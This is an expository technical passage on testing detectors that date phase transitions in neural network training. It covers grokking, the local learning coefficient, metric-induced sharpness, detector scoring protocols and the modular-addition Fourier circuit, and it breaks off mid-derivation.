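# Testing training-stage detectors on neural network transitions that are already understood

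## Training transitions and the methods that date them

Neural networks improve gradually through most of their training, but they learn some things within a small part of it. A network that has only memorized its arithmetic examples can go on to solve nearly all new ones, and a language model can begin to copy patterns from earlier in a text within a narrow window of training. Researchers usually call these episodes phase transitions and have proposed many methods for dating them from saved copies of a network. This work belongs to developmental interpretability, the study of how a network's mechanisms form, which Kendiukhov (2025) compares to embryology in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*. Nobody knows the right dates for a large model, so it is hard to tell a good method from a bad one. Researchers can check the methods in a few small settings where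 they have already worked out what the network learns and when.

### Training runs and transitions

A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training run starts from random weights and adjusts them in repeated steps. Each step passes a batch of examples through the network, computes the loss (a number that grows as the predictions get worse), and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. That direction comes from the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. They also keep some examples out of training, because accuracy on these held-out examples distinguishes a network that has found the rule from one that has memorized the answers.

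The date of a transition can vary widely with the seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a small transformer, the architecture behind language models, to add numbers modulo 97, using 30 different seeds. Every run fitted its training data within 250 steps. One run never reached 95% held-out accuracy in its 25,000 steps, and the other 29 reached it anywhere from step 6,500 to step 21,000. Generalization that arrives this long after memorization is called grokking. Because its date differs between runs, a detector tuned on one seed has to find a different date on the next.

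Here, a transition is a change in what a network computes that takes up a short part of its training run. Physicists use the term more strictly. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that a true phase transition exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system, and that finite systems show a smoothed version. Transitions in real networks are therefore spread over multiple training steps, and it is often more accurate to date them to a range of steps than to a single one.

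A network's behaviour and its internal mechanism also need not change at the same time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, give grokking as the clearest example: the mechanism that generalizes grows gradually while the network still relies on memorization, and held-out accuracy jumps only once the new mechanism dominates. The choice of metric can also make a change look sharper. Exact-match accuracy counts an answer as correct only if all of it is right, so it can jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. This explains some reported jumps but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous measures.

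The opposite problem is that a real transition can have almost no visible effect on the average loss. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a dataset out of 500 separate subtasks, some common and most rare. On each subtask the loss stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the overall loss fell smoothly. The $k$-th most common subtask appears with probability proportional to $k^{-1.4}$, so the hundredth makes up about 0.05% of the examples. When a network goes from guessing on that subtask to solving it perfectly, the average loss falls by only about 1/1,800 as much as the loss on that subtask, which is too little to see on a plot of the whole run.

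Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) observe in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that even a single example's loss curve can blur together several skills learned at different times. They split each example's loss further, by direction of movement in weight space, and then group the examples whose curves bend at the same time. In three-digit addition, clustering the ordinary loss curves recovered only the digit positions, while clustering the split curves also recovered the skill of carrying a digit.

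### What detectors read

A detector is any rule that uses measurements from a training run to raise alarms or mark stage boundaries, the steps at which one period of development ends and the next begins. Detectors differ most in which measurements they use, and this largely determines how much a researcher must know in advance.

Dating a transition from the loss curve takes the least computation. A transition that affects many predictions at once appears as a bump in the curve and a peak in its derivative. Most transitions are too small to appear this way, as Barez and colleagues note, so a flat derivative is not evidence that no transition happened.

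Researchers who already have a capability in mind can measure behaviour on a task that tests it. For a language model's ability to use earlier text, a common score is the loss at the 500th token of a passage minus the loss at the 50th (a token is a word or a piece of one). The subtraction removes most of what the model would get right anyway and leaves the gain from longer context. Held-out accuracy in a grokking run is the same type of measurement. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) uses a little more detail from the outputs. Its detector tracks the whole distribution of log-probabilities that a network assigns to correct answers, and raises an alarm when a residual computed from that distribution exceeds a set multiple of the run's baseline for several windows in a row.

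A progress measure uses knowledge of a learned mechanism to show how far that mechanism has formed. Researchers usually have to identify the mechanism in the finished network before they can apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. One such mechanism is the induction head, an attention head (one of the units that move information between positions in a transformer) that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps predict the token that followed it. It normally relies on a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, therefore raises an alarm when the strongest previous-token attention in the first layer passes 0.10, before the induction head is complete.

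Other detectors use statistics of the weights or gradients and assume nothing about the mechanism. One such statistic is the effective rank of a weight matrix, which measures roughly how many directions the matrix uses. It is the exponential of the entropy of the matrix's singular values (its stretching factors along perpendicular directions) after they are divided by their sum. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, and four in the ratio 7:1:1:1 give about 2.6. In the modular-addition transformers of Mehendale and Chopra, effective rank fell by about 60% in runs that grokked and by 15–23% in runs that only memorized. A sudden fall may mark a stage boundary, but here the fall was steepest about 900 steps after held-out accuracy reached 95%. Similar detectors use activations, the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer, or feed several measurements into a hidden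 Markov model, which divides the run into discrete phases.

The remaining approach uses the geometry of the loss landscape, the surface obtained by plotting the loss over all possible weights. Researchers usually measure this geometry with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes curvature. At a minimum of a neural network's loss, many directions have no curvature, and the Hessian cannot distinguish a direction in which the loss never changes from one in which it rises slowly at first and steeply later. The local learning coefficient was designed for minima of this kind.

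### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics due largely to Sumio Watanabe. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned it into something one can estimate for a network. Take weights $w^*$ at a local minimum of the loss, and consider all nearby weights whose loss is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the minimum. Call the volume of that set $V(\epsilon)$. As the tolerance goes to zero the volume shrinks according to

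$$V(\epsilon) \sim c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. The constant $c$ does not matter for the definition. The multiplicity $m$ is a positive integer, and in the simplest cases it equals 1 and the logarithm disappears.

With a single weight, the volume is a length. For the loss $w^2$, the condition $w^2 \le \epsilon$ holds between $-\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $V(\epsilon) = 2\epsilon^{1/2}$ and the LLC is 1/2. For $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the interval is 0.02 wide for $w^2$ and 0.2 wide for $w^4$. The flatter minimum of $w^4$ leaves more room for weights that are almost as good, and its lower LLC makes it "more degenerate".

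Multiplying the loss by a constant changes $c$ but not $\lambda$, so $100w^2$ also has an LLC of 1/2, and the LLC does not depend on how tightly a quadratic valley curves. When the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, the exponents add: $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. A weight with no effect on the loss contributes nothing, so the LLC is something like a count of the parameters in use, in units of one half. The exponents do not add for products. The low-loss region of $w_1^2 w_2^2$ on a square around the origin is a cross with arms along both axes, and its area shrinks like $\epsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\epsilon)$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. Lau and colleagues also interpret the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss region when an already small tolerance is halved.

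Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. The estimator disturbs the weights and sees how much the loss rises:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

Here $w^*$ is the checkpoint under study, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $L_n$ is the average loss over them. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over random weights $w$ with density proportional to $\exp(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2)$. This density favors low-loss weights, and its second term, with strength $\gamma$, keeps the samples close to the checkpoint. The inverse temperature $\beta$, by default $1/\log n$, sets how strongly the loss constrains the samples. The factor $n\beta$ in front cancels the effect of the same factor in the density, leaving only the exponent.

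Both one-weight examples confirm this if $\gamma$ is negligible. Under the density $\exp(-tw^2)$, where $t = n\beta$, the average of $w^2$ is $1/(2t)$, and multiplying by $t$ gives 1/2. Under $\exp(-tw^4)$, the average of $w^4$ is $1/(4t)$, which gives 1/4. A stronger pull towards $w^*$ biases the estimate, which for $w^2$ drops from 1/2 to 1/3 when $\gamma = t$.

For a real network, the samples usually come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at the checkpoint and takes steps that each combine a small-batch gradient, a pull back towards $w^*$, and random noise. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran 20 SGLD chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint of a language model with about 3 million parameters. The sampling took around 200 GPU-hours for the whole run.

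The LLC is defined at a local minimum, but a network in the middle of training is generally not at one. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) warn in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* that a chain can then move to weights with lower loss than the checkpoint, and the estimate can be negative. Hoogland and colleagues got stable curves throughout training with a strong enough $\gamma$, but they regard the reason as an open problem. Small networks whose exact LLC is known allow a separate check on accuracy.

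### Stage boundaries at plateaus

A detector needs a rule for dividing an LLC curve into stages. Hoogland and colleagues place the boundaries at plateaus. To find these, they estimate the LLC at each checkpoint, smooth the estimates, and compute the slope against the logarithm of the training step. They mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero, or wherever its absolute value reaches a local minimum below a small tolerance. Each stage is then a stretch in which the LLC mostly rises or mostly falls, with a brief plateau at either end. They choose the amount of smoothing and the tolerance, and changing either can move the boundaries.

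The reason for cutting at pauses comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner does not hold one set of weights. It spreads probability over all of them and shifts that probability, the posterior, as data arrive. How much of it a neighbourhood of a minimum $w^*$ receives depends on the neighbourhood's free energy, which to leading order is

$$F_n \approx nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n.$$

Solutions with lower free energy are more probable. A lower loss or a lower LLC reduces free energy, and because $n$ grows much faster than $\log n$, the loss matters more as data accumulate.

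Suppose a simple solution has loss 0.20 and LLC 5, and a more accurate one has loss 0.19 and LLC 50. With few data, the simple solution has the lower free energy because its LLC is lower. The two free energies become equal when $0.01n = 45\log n$, at about 48,600 examples. A thousand examples before that point, the odds are several thousand to one for the simple solution, and a thousand examples after it they are about as long for the accurate one. The posterior therefore moves almost all at once to the solution with lower loss and higher LLC, and a plot of the LLC would show a flat stretch, a jump, and another flat stretch. Hoogland and colleagues expect the changes to be slower in large networks, with the flat stretches reduced to short pauses, and the plateau rule is used to look for those pauses.

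This is a fairly loose analogy, because gradient descent follows a single set of weights and its progress is measured in steps, not in the number of examples the posterior is conditioned on. The example also explains only increases in the LLC, but the LLC fell during some of the stages in the two transformers. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, though no full theory accounts for these stages.

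The rule has still done reasonably well. It divided the language model's training into five stages, with boundaries at about steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. It also divided the training of a second transformer, trained on regression problems, into five stages. In each model, Hoogland and colleagues then found changes in behaviour or internal structure that matched four of the five stages. The rule's main advantage over progress measures is that it does not require knowing the mechanisms in advance. Hessian statistics for the regression model revealed only one of its four boundaries.

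### The need for a known answer

They found no matching change for the last stage of each model. When they repeated the language-model run with five seeds, the first four stages appeared every time, but in three of the runs the rule split the last stage further. The experiment can't show whether the extra boundaries mark a real change that nobody measured or are noise, which is high in late LLC estimates.

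Other rules are less suitable, because some of them always return a date, even when there was no transition. Kangaslahti and colleagues date the start of a breakthrough to the step where a curve's acceleration is greatest, and every curve has such a step. For a loss that decays as a plain exponential, with no transition, the formula returns the earliest checkpoint where it can be computed. A rule with a threshold can return nothing, but its answer depends on where its designer set the threshold. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) counts a transition in an image classifier whenever a measure of how well a layer separates the classes changes by more than 5% of its starting value between one pass through the data and the next. The study used that threshold throughout, without a full sweep of alternatives.

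Finding some change near a boundary afterwards is weak support for that boundary, since a network in training is always changing in some respect. A signal that rises before a transition is not enough either, because it may also rise when no transition follows. Mehendale and Chopra found that a measure of how periodic a network's hidden units are rises before grokking, but also rises in every network that never groks. Howe's previous-token alarm went off in all 10 runs on an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful in itself and the induction ability could not form. The experimenters discovered these failures only because they had included negative runs, in which the transition never happens.

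To tell whether a detector has put a boundary in the wrong place, researchers need a testbed, which is a training setting where they understand the transition independently of that detector. This understanding can come from reverse-engineering the mechanism, solving the training equations, or planting the skill in the data. The testbed provides a reference date, which is the step or range of steps at which the transition happened. A boundary far from that date counts as an error, even if it looks natural on the curve.

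## What counts as the true date, and how a detector is scored

A reference date can come from a network's behaviour, a known mechanism, a solved model or planted data. These sources support different claims about what happened at the dated step, and their dates can differ by thousands of steps. The same alarm can therefore count as early, on time or late, depending on which date a researcher uses to score it.

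### Four sources of a reference date

The simplest reference date is the step at which a score crosses a threshold, such as the 95% held-out accuracy that Mehendale and Chopra use for grokking. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* uses 99%. *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026), which compares optimizers (rules for updating the weights), uses the first of five consecutive evaluations at 99% or more, so that one lucky evaluation can't set the date. Thresholds are easy to compute and reproduce, but they only show that the network's answers had changed by a certain step, and the mechanism behind those answers may have formed much earlier.

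Researchers have to find the mechanism before they can date it. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 and found that it represents numbers as waves of five frequencies. They confirmed this by showing that removing those frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. They could then measure how well the network would have done at each step of training with only those five frequencies.

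This supports a claim about when the mechanism formed, but not quite the claim that it caused the ability. As Barez and colleagues point out, removing a mechanism from a finished network shows only that the network needs it at that checkpoint. To show that the mechanism's formation produced the ability, researchers have to alter the formation itself, for example by changing the architecture so the mechanism can form sooner and checking whether the ability also comes sooner.

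For some very simple networks, researchers can solve the training equations and calculate when the network will learn each part of its task. The standard case is deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity between layers. The date is calculated before the run begins, so nobody can adjust it to suit a detector. But it is reliable only when the network satisfies the formula's assumptions, and most networks of interest don't.

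Controlling the training data mainly lets experimenters determine whether a transition can happen. If the training text contains nothing from which a network could learn a skill, an alarm for that skill is false. If experimenters add the relevant examples at step 10,000, the network can't learn the skill from them any earlier, but it may learn it much later, so they still need a behavioural or internal measure to date the transition. A run without the key examples may also differ from a normal run in more than the missing skill. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data increased memorization of the information that remained.

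### Different dates for one change

In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the mechanism formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data, which here is also one training step). The loss on held-out examples dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network shed what it had memorized. An alarm at epoch 5,000 would therefore be more than 4,000 epochs early by the behavioural date, but in the middle of the transition by the internal date.

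Even a purely behavioural date is a single point in a fairly wide transition. Across the 29 transformers that grokked in Mehendale and Chopra's experiment, average held-out accuracy was 16% 3,000 steps before the 95% date, 82% 500 steps before it, and 97% on the date. Two progress measures taken from Nanda and colleagues reached their halfway points about 2,000 and 1,000 steps before the date. An alarm 2,000 steps before the 95% date would look like a useful early warning, even though accuracy was by then already far above the 1% that guessing would give and anyone watching the accuracy curve would have noticed the rise.

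A range, such as the steps between 10% and 95% accuracy, avoids this problem, because an alarm then counts as coming before, during or after the transition. Dates can still be off by up to 250 steps, however good the measure is, because this experiment has only one checkpoint every 250 steps.

### Sharpness that comes from the metric

A threshold can also produce a date for a change that was never sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear abruptly as language models get larger. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$, and the answer is $L$ tokens long. If errors are independent, then

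$$\text{exact-match accuracy} \approx p^L, \qquad \text{expected number of wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p).$$

For a five-token answer, as the probability $p$ of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls by exactly one each time, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Both metrics reflect the same improvement in the model, but only accuracy appears to rise sharply. Token errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published curves.

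They also point to the size of the test set. At $p = 0.3$, accuracy on five-token answers is about 0.24%, so a test of 100 questions will usually have no correct answers, and the model will look unable to do the task. When they gave models from the GPT-3 family more arithmetic questions, even the smaller ones scored above chance. When they scored the same answers by the number of token edits needed to correct them, the curves were smooth instead of showing jumps.

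The pattern extends beyond arithmetic. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the right option is the most probable. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, so some combinations would probably show a jump by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump in networks that reconstruct images, by counting the images whose error fell below a cutoff.

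Their experiments compare models of different sizes, but the same formula applies if $p$ rises over training steps. Suppose the reference date is the step at which exact-match accuracy reaches 50%. The network reaches that accuracy at $p = 0.5$ for one-token answers, $p = 0.87$ for five-token answers, and $p = 0.97$ for twenty-token answers. The date therefore moves later as the answers get longer, even though the network learns at the same pace in each case.

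Schaeffer and colleagues leave open the possibility of real jumps, and several later studies have looked for them with continuous measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) followed models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. On two collections of exam questions, all three models stayed at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The turning point remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct choice. This is good evidence that improvement has a starting point, but weaker evidence that it is sudden, because the scores climbed gradually from there.

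In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of seeds and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters according to whether they could handle the longer numbers. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous counterpart of exact match. So the split between success and failure was real, but an apparent jump from one model size to the next could come from a smooth rise in the probability of success, and researchers who train one run per setting can't tell whether it does.

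Neither of these studies settles how quickly a single run changes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) addresses this by tracking several continuous measures during training, including word length and vocabulary, and finds that they shift together. Some agreement is expected because the measures are so closely related. The split loss curves of Kangaslahti and colleagues show one reason a continuous measure can miss a sudden change. The curves for two groups of similar noun phrases moved in opposite directions at the same time, so their changes partly cancelled in the total.

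The objection also applies to internal measurements. Mehendale and Chopra also trained a simpler network with one hidden layer, and counted how many directions of its first weight matrix it needed by deleting the weakest until held-out accuracy fell. The count dropped from 110 to 65 soon after grokking, which could be mistaken for a reorganization. But the number of directions needed to keep the outputs themselves within 10% of their original values stayed at about 122. The gap between the right answer and the runner-up had grown, so more directions could be deleted before the network's answers changed.

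*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking a claimed jump against other metrics, other subsets of the data, other prompts and the underlying mechanism. A testbed's transition doesn't need to pass all of these checks, but a date that disappears under a continuous score is a poor reference for judging a detector. The practical solution is to use a continuous score to measure whether and how fast the network changed, and a threshold only to choose which training step to call the date.

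### Explaining a boundary and predicting one

If researchers look for a nearby change only after a detector has drawn a boundary, they have many chances to find one. Suppose they examine 20 independent measurements, and each changes noticeably near 10% of the points in a run. The probability that at least one changes near a randomly placed boundary is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

Now suppose the transition is fixed in advance, and the detector has to place a single boundary within 250 steps of it in a run of 25,000 steps. A random boundary succeeds 2% of the time, so a hit is much harder to explain as luck than in the first case, even though plots of the two results might look the same.

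Researchers have to count boundaries that have no interpretation, as Hoogland and colleagues did. If they drop the unmatched ones, even a rule that marks a boundary every 500 steps looks perfect, because it always lands within 250 steps of the transition. In a run of 25,000 steps, however, about 49 of its 50 boundaries will be spurious. A fair score needs both the share of known transitions with a boundary nearby and the share of boundaries with a known transition nearby. The second share can be unfair to a detector, because a run may contain real changes that nobody has identified. Small testbeds in which little else happens reduce this problem.

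Fixing a measure on some runs and checking it on others is a partial safeguard. Mehendale and Chopra defined their timing measure on 15 seeds and then trained 15 more. On average, the steepest fall in effective rank came 964 steps after the 95% date in the first group and 850 steps after it in the second. They also reported all nine significance tests in their replication, including one that was not significant after correction for multiple testing. Together, the second group's results and the full reporting make it unlikely that they had tuned the measure to the first group.

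Predicting a transition before it happens is even harder. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their progress measures explain grokking but do not provide a way to forecast when it will occur. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning is retrospective, and nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition in advance.

### Howe's scoring rules

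Howe proposes a protocol for testing such predictions. It begins with the event, which must be the first crossing of an absolute behavioural criterion that one stray evaluation can't trigger. For induction, the criterion is an advantage of at least 2 nats in predicting repeated text, on two evaluations in a row. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and 2 nats means the model gives the right token about 7.4 times the probability.)

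Howe had earlier defined the event as the point where a run reached 50% of its own maximum score. This definition failed twice. In one case, an outlier late in training shifted the date for one of the Pythia models, a public family of language models with saved checkpoints. For example, suppose a score rises from 0 to 4 around step 6,000 and stays there. Half the maximum is 2, so the date is about step 6,000. If a single evaluation at step 90,000 then gives a score of 9, half the maximum becomes 4.5, which the run first reaches at step 90,000. The date moves by about 84,000 steps even though the network's behaviour at step 6,000 is the same.

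A relative criterion has two other defects. Nobody can apply it until the run ends, because the maximum may still rise. It also assigns a transition date to runs that have no transition, because even pure noise reaches half its own maximum at some point.

With the event fixed, the detector reads the run's measurements in order and may raise one alarm. Its lead time is the step of the event minus the step of the alarm. An alarm after the event scores zero, and no alarm at all counts as a miss. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative runs in which the detector raises an alarm. Howe sorts negative runs into three groups:

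- Budget-censored runs would have made the transition with more training. An alarm on one of them may well be correct.
- Structurally blocked runs have learned the wrong structure, and the ability doesn't appear.
- Manufactured runs can't make the transition because the experimenter has removed something it requires, such as all repetition in the training text of a model that would otherwise learn induction.

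It isn't always clear whether a run should count as a positive or a negative. The one seed that failed to grok in Mehendale and Chopra's main experiment might have grokked with more training, because the slowest of the others grokked only late in the run. Manufactured negatives avoid this uncertainty, which is why Howe considers them mandatory for claims about false alarms.

Researchers choose the detector's threshold using only training runs, where the false-alarm rate must not exceed 5%. Howe also requires at least five negatives on each side of every split between training and test runs, after a cap based on a single negative gave a useless fit. With only five, the observed rate moves in steps of 20 percentage points, so a 5% cap allows no false alarms. Even if a detector raises no alarm on any of the five, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 45% (the upper limit of a one-sided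 95% confidence interval). It would take 59 negatives without a false alarm to bring that limit below 5%. Howe's best detector raised no alarms on 33 manufactured negatives, which puts the limit at about 9%. That result is strong for this field, but Howe's term "certified" slightly overstates it.

A forecast of a particular step must also include an interval. Howe sets the interval's width from the errors on calibration runs, then reports how many events in other runs fall inside it.

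The last requirement is blind validation. The experimenter freezes every constant, records the frozen rule publicly, trains fresh runs, and scores them once. This prevents anyone from adjusting a threshold after seeing where the events fell. Howe's records are in Howe's own public code repository, which offers somewhat less protection than an independent registry would.

### Perfect ranking without warning

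Howe requires two numbers for every detector, its ranking skill and its lead time, because a detector can have perfect ranking skill and still be useless as a warning. In an invented example of ten runs, five make a transition and five are manufactured negatives. Detector A raises an alarm when the training loss falls below a fixed value, detector B when an early component of the mechanism appears, and detector C at step 1,000 in every run.

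| Run | Transition | Alarm from A | Alarm from B | Alarm from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 5,200 | 5,250 | 4,500 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 6,100 | 6,150 | 4,300 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 9,000 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 1,000 |
| 6–10 | none | none | none | 1,000 in each |
| Median lead | | 0 | 1,100 | 5,100 |
| False-alarm rate | | 0% | 0% | 100% |

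Detector A separates the positive runs from the negative ones perfectly, and its alarms come in the same order as the transitions, so its rank correlation is 1. But every alarm comes at the transition or just after it. Detector B puts runs 2 and 3 in the wrong order, which lowers its rank correlation to 0.9, but it always gives at least 700 steps of warning. Detector A would score highest if only ranking counted, while Detector C would score highest on lead time alone, even though its alarms carry no information.

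Howe ran into this problem after registering rank correlation as the only measure for comparing two detectors of induction. A rule based on the training loss tied with the previous-token alarm on that measure, but the rule's median lead was 50 steps, compared with 975 for the alarm.

A detector can also rank runs well and still raise many false alarms. The grokking detector in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* has an AUROC of about 0.93, so it scores a random run that groks above a random run that doesn't about 93% of the time. At the study's chosen threshold, it still raised alarms on 6 of the 12 runs that didn't grok. AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds, but a user has to pick one. The detector caught four of the five runs that grokked, and its median lead of 1,068 steps is calculated from only those four.

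## Modular addition: a delayed transition with a known circuit

Addition modulo a prime $p$ is the standard setting for studying grokking, because researchers understand what the trained network computes in almost complete detail. The sum of $a$ and $b$ modulo $p$ is the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by $p$, so 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1. The network receives $a$ and $b$ as symbols that carry no information about size or order, and it produces a score for each possible answer $c$ from 0 to $p-1$.

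The task is a table with $p^2$ entries, one for each pair of inputs. For $p = 113$, Nanda and colleagues trained on a random 30% of the 12,769 pairs, about 3,830, and tested on the rest. A network can fit the training pairs by memorizing them, but this doesn't help with the test pairs.

### The delay

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported that networks trained on part of an operation's table can learn to fill in the missing entries long after they have fitted the others. They trained small transformers on many operations, and their best-known curve comes from division modulo 97, with half of the table used for training. Training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps, but held-out accuracy hardly moved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to match it.

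Division modulo a prime is closely related to modular addition because every nonzero number modulo the prime is a power of one fixed number, so dividing two numbers means subtracting their exponents. For a network that receives numbers only as symbols, division modulo 97 (leaving out zero) is the same task as subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed.

The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network sees. For a table of rearrangements of five objects, when the network trained on around 25–30% of the entries, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalization by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes this time five to eight times as long. Power and colleagues found that weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes they tried. They left it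 out of the million-step run to show how late generalization can begin.

### The learned algorithm

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer. Its first weight matrix, the embedding, places the input numbers on circles. For a frequency $k$, it maps $a$ to the point $(\cos(w_k a), \sin(w_k a))$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, and does the same for $b$.

Write $x$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $y$ for the angle $w_k b$, so that $x + y = w_k(a+b)$. The middle of the network multiplies the coordinates and combines the products:

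$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y,$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y.$$

This rotates the point for $a$ by the angle for $b$. Going past the top of the circle brings the point back round, so the remainder needs no separate calculation. The output weights then compare the result with every candidate answer:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each frequency. Each cosine is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $p$.

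Take $p = 7$, $a = 3$, $b = 5$ and the single frequency $k = 1$, so that $w_1$ is about 51.4 degrees. The point for 3 is (−0.901, 0.434), and the point for 5 is (−0.223, −0.975). The first identity gives 0.200 + 0.423 = 0.623, and the second gives −0.097 + 0.878 = 0.782. These are the coordinates of the point for 1. Comparing them with the seven candidates gives the following scores.

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
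|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The right answer scores 1, which is 0.38 more than the best wrong answer. With 113 positions on the circle, however, the best wrong answer on any one frequency scores 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from several frequencies. The one Nanda and colleagues analyzed used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies have equal strength, that answer scores about 1.4 in total and the right one scores 5.

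### Evidence for the circuit

A sum of this form, with five fitted strengths, explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 also fit this account, each closely following a simple formula in a single frequency. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

Ablations, in which researchers delete part of a network to see how its performance changes, give stronger evidence. The output weights use ten directions from the hidden layer, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Deleting them raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. The four networks trained with other seeds gave similar results, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies.

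### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues based two progress measures on the ablations. For both, they first wrote a checkpoint's output scores over all input pairs as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$.

Restricted loss is the loss computed from only the constant term and the waves $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ at the key frequencies. It falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with the key frequencies deleted. A memorized table is spread over all the frequencies, so deleting a few barely affects it. Excluded loss therefore rises when the network comes to depend on the circuit even for pairs it had already memorized.

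These measures divide the main run into three phases.

| Measure | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | begins to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Concentration on few frequencies | nearly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

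The total size of the weights falls during circuit formation and falls faster during cleanup, so Nanda and colleagues think weight decay drives both phases. Memorization was complete by about epoch 1,400 in all five seeds, but the timing of the two later phases varied across seeds.

Both measures require the key frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues describe a way to compute excluded loss without knowing them, by deleting each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and taking the largest result. This gave broadly similar curves.

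### Gromov's exact weights

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the task without any training. The network has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit squares its input. A unit with frequency $k$ computes

$$\left[\cos(w_k a + \varphi_k) + \cos(w_k b + \psi_k)\right]^2,$$

and its weight to the answer $c$ is $\cos(w_k c + \chi_k)$. The Greek letters are phases, which shift the waves sideways.

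Squaring the sum produces a product of the two cosines, and this product contains the term $\cos(w_k(a+b) + \varphi_k + \psi_k)$. Multiplying by the output weight then gives

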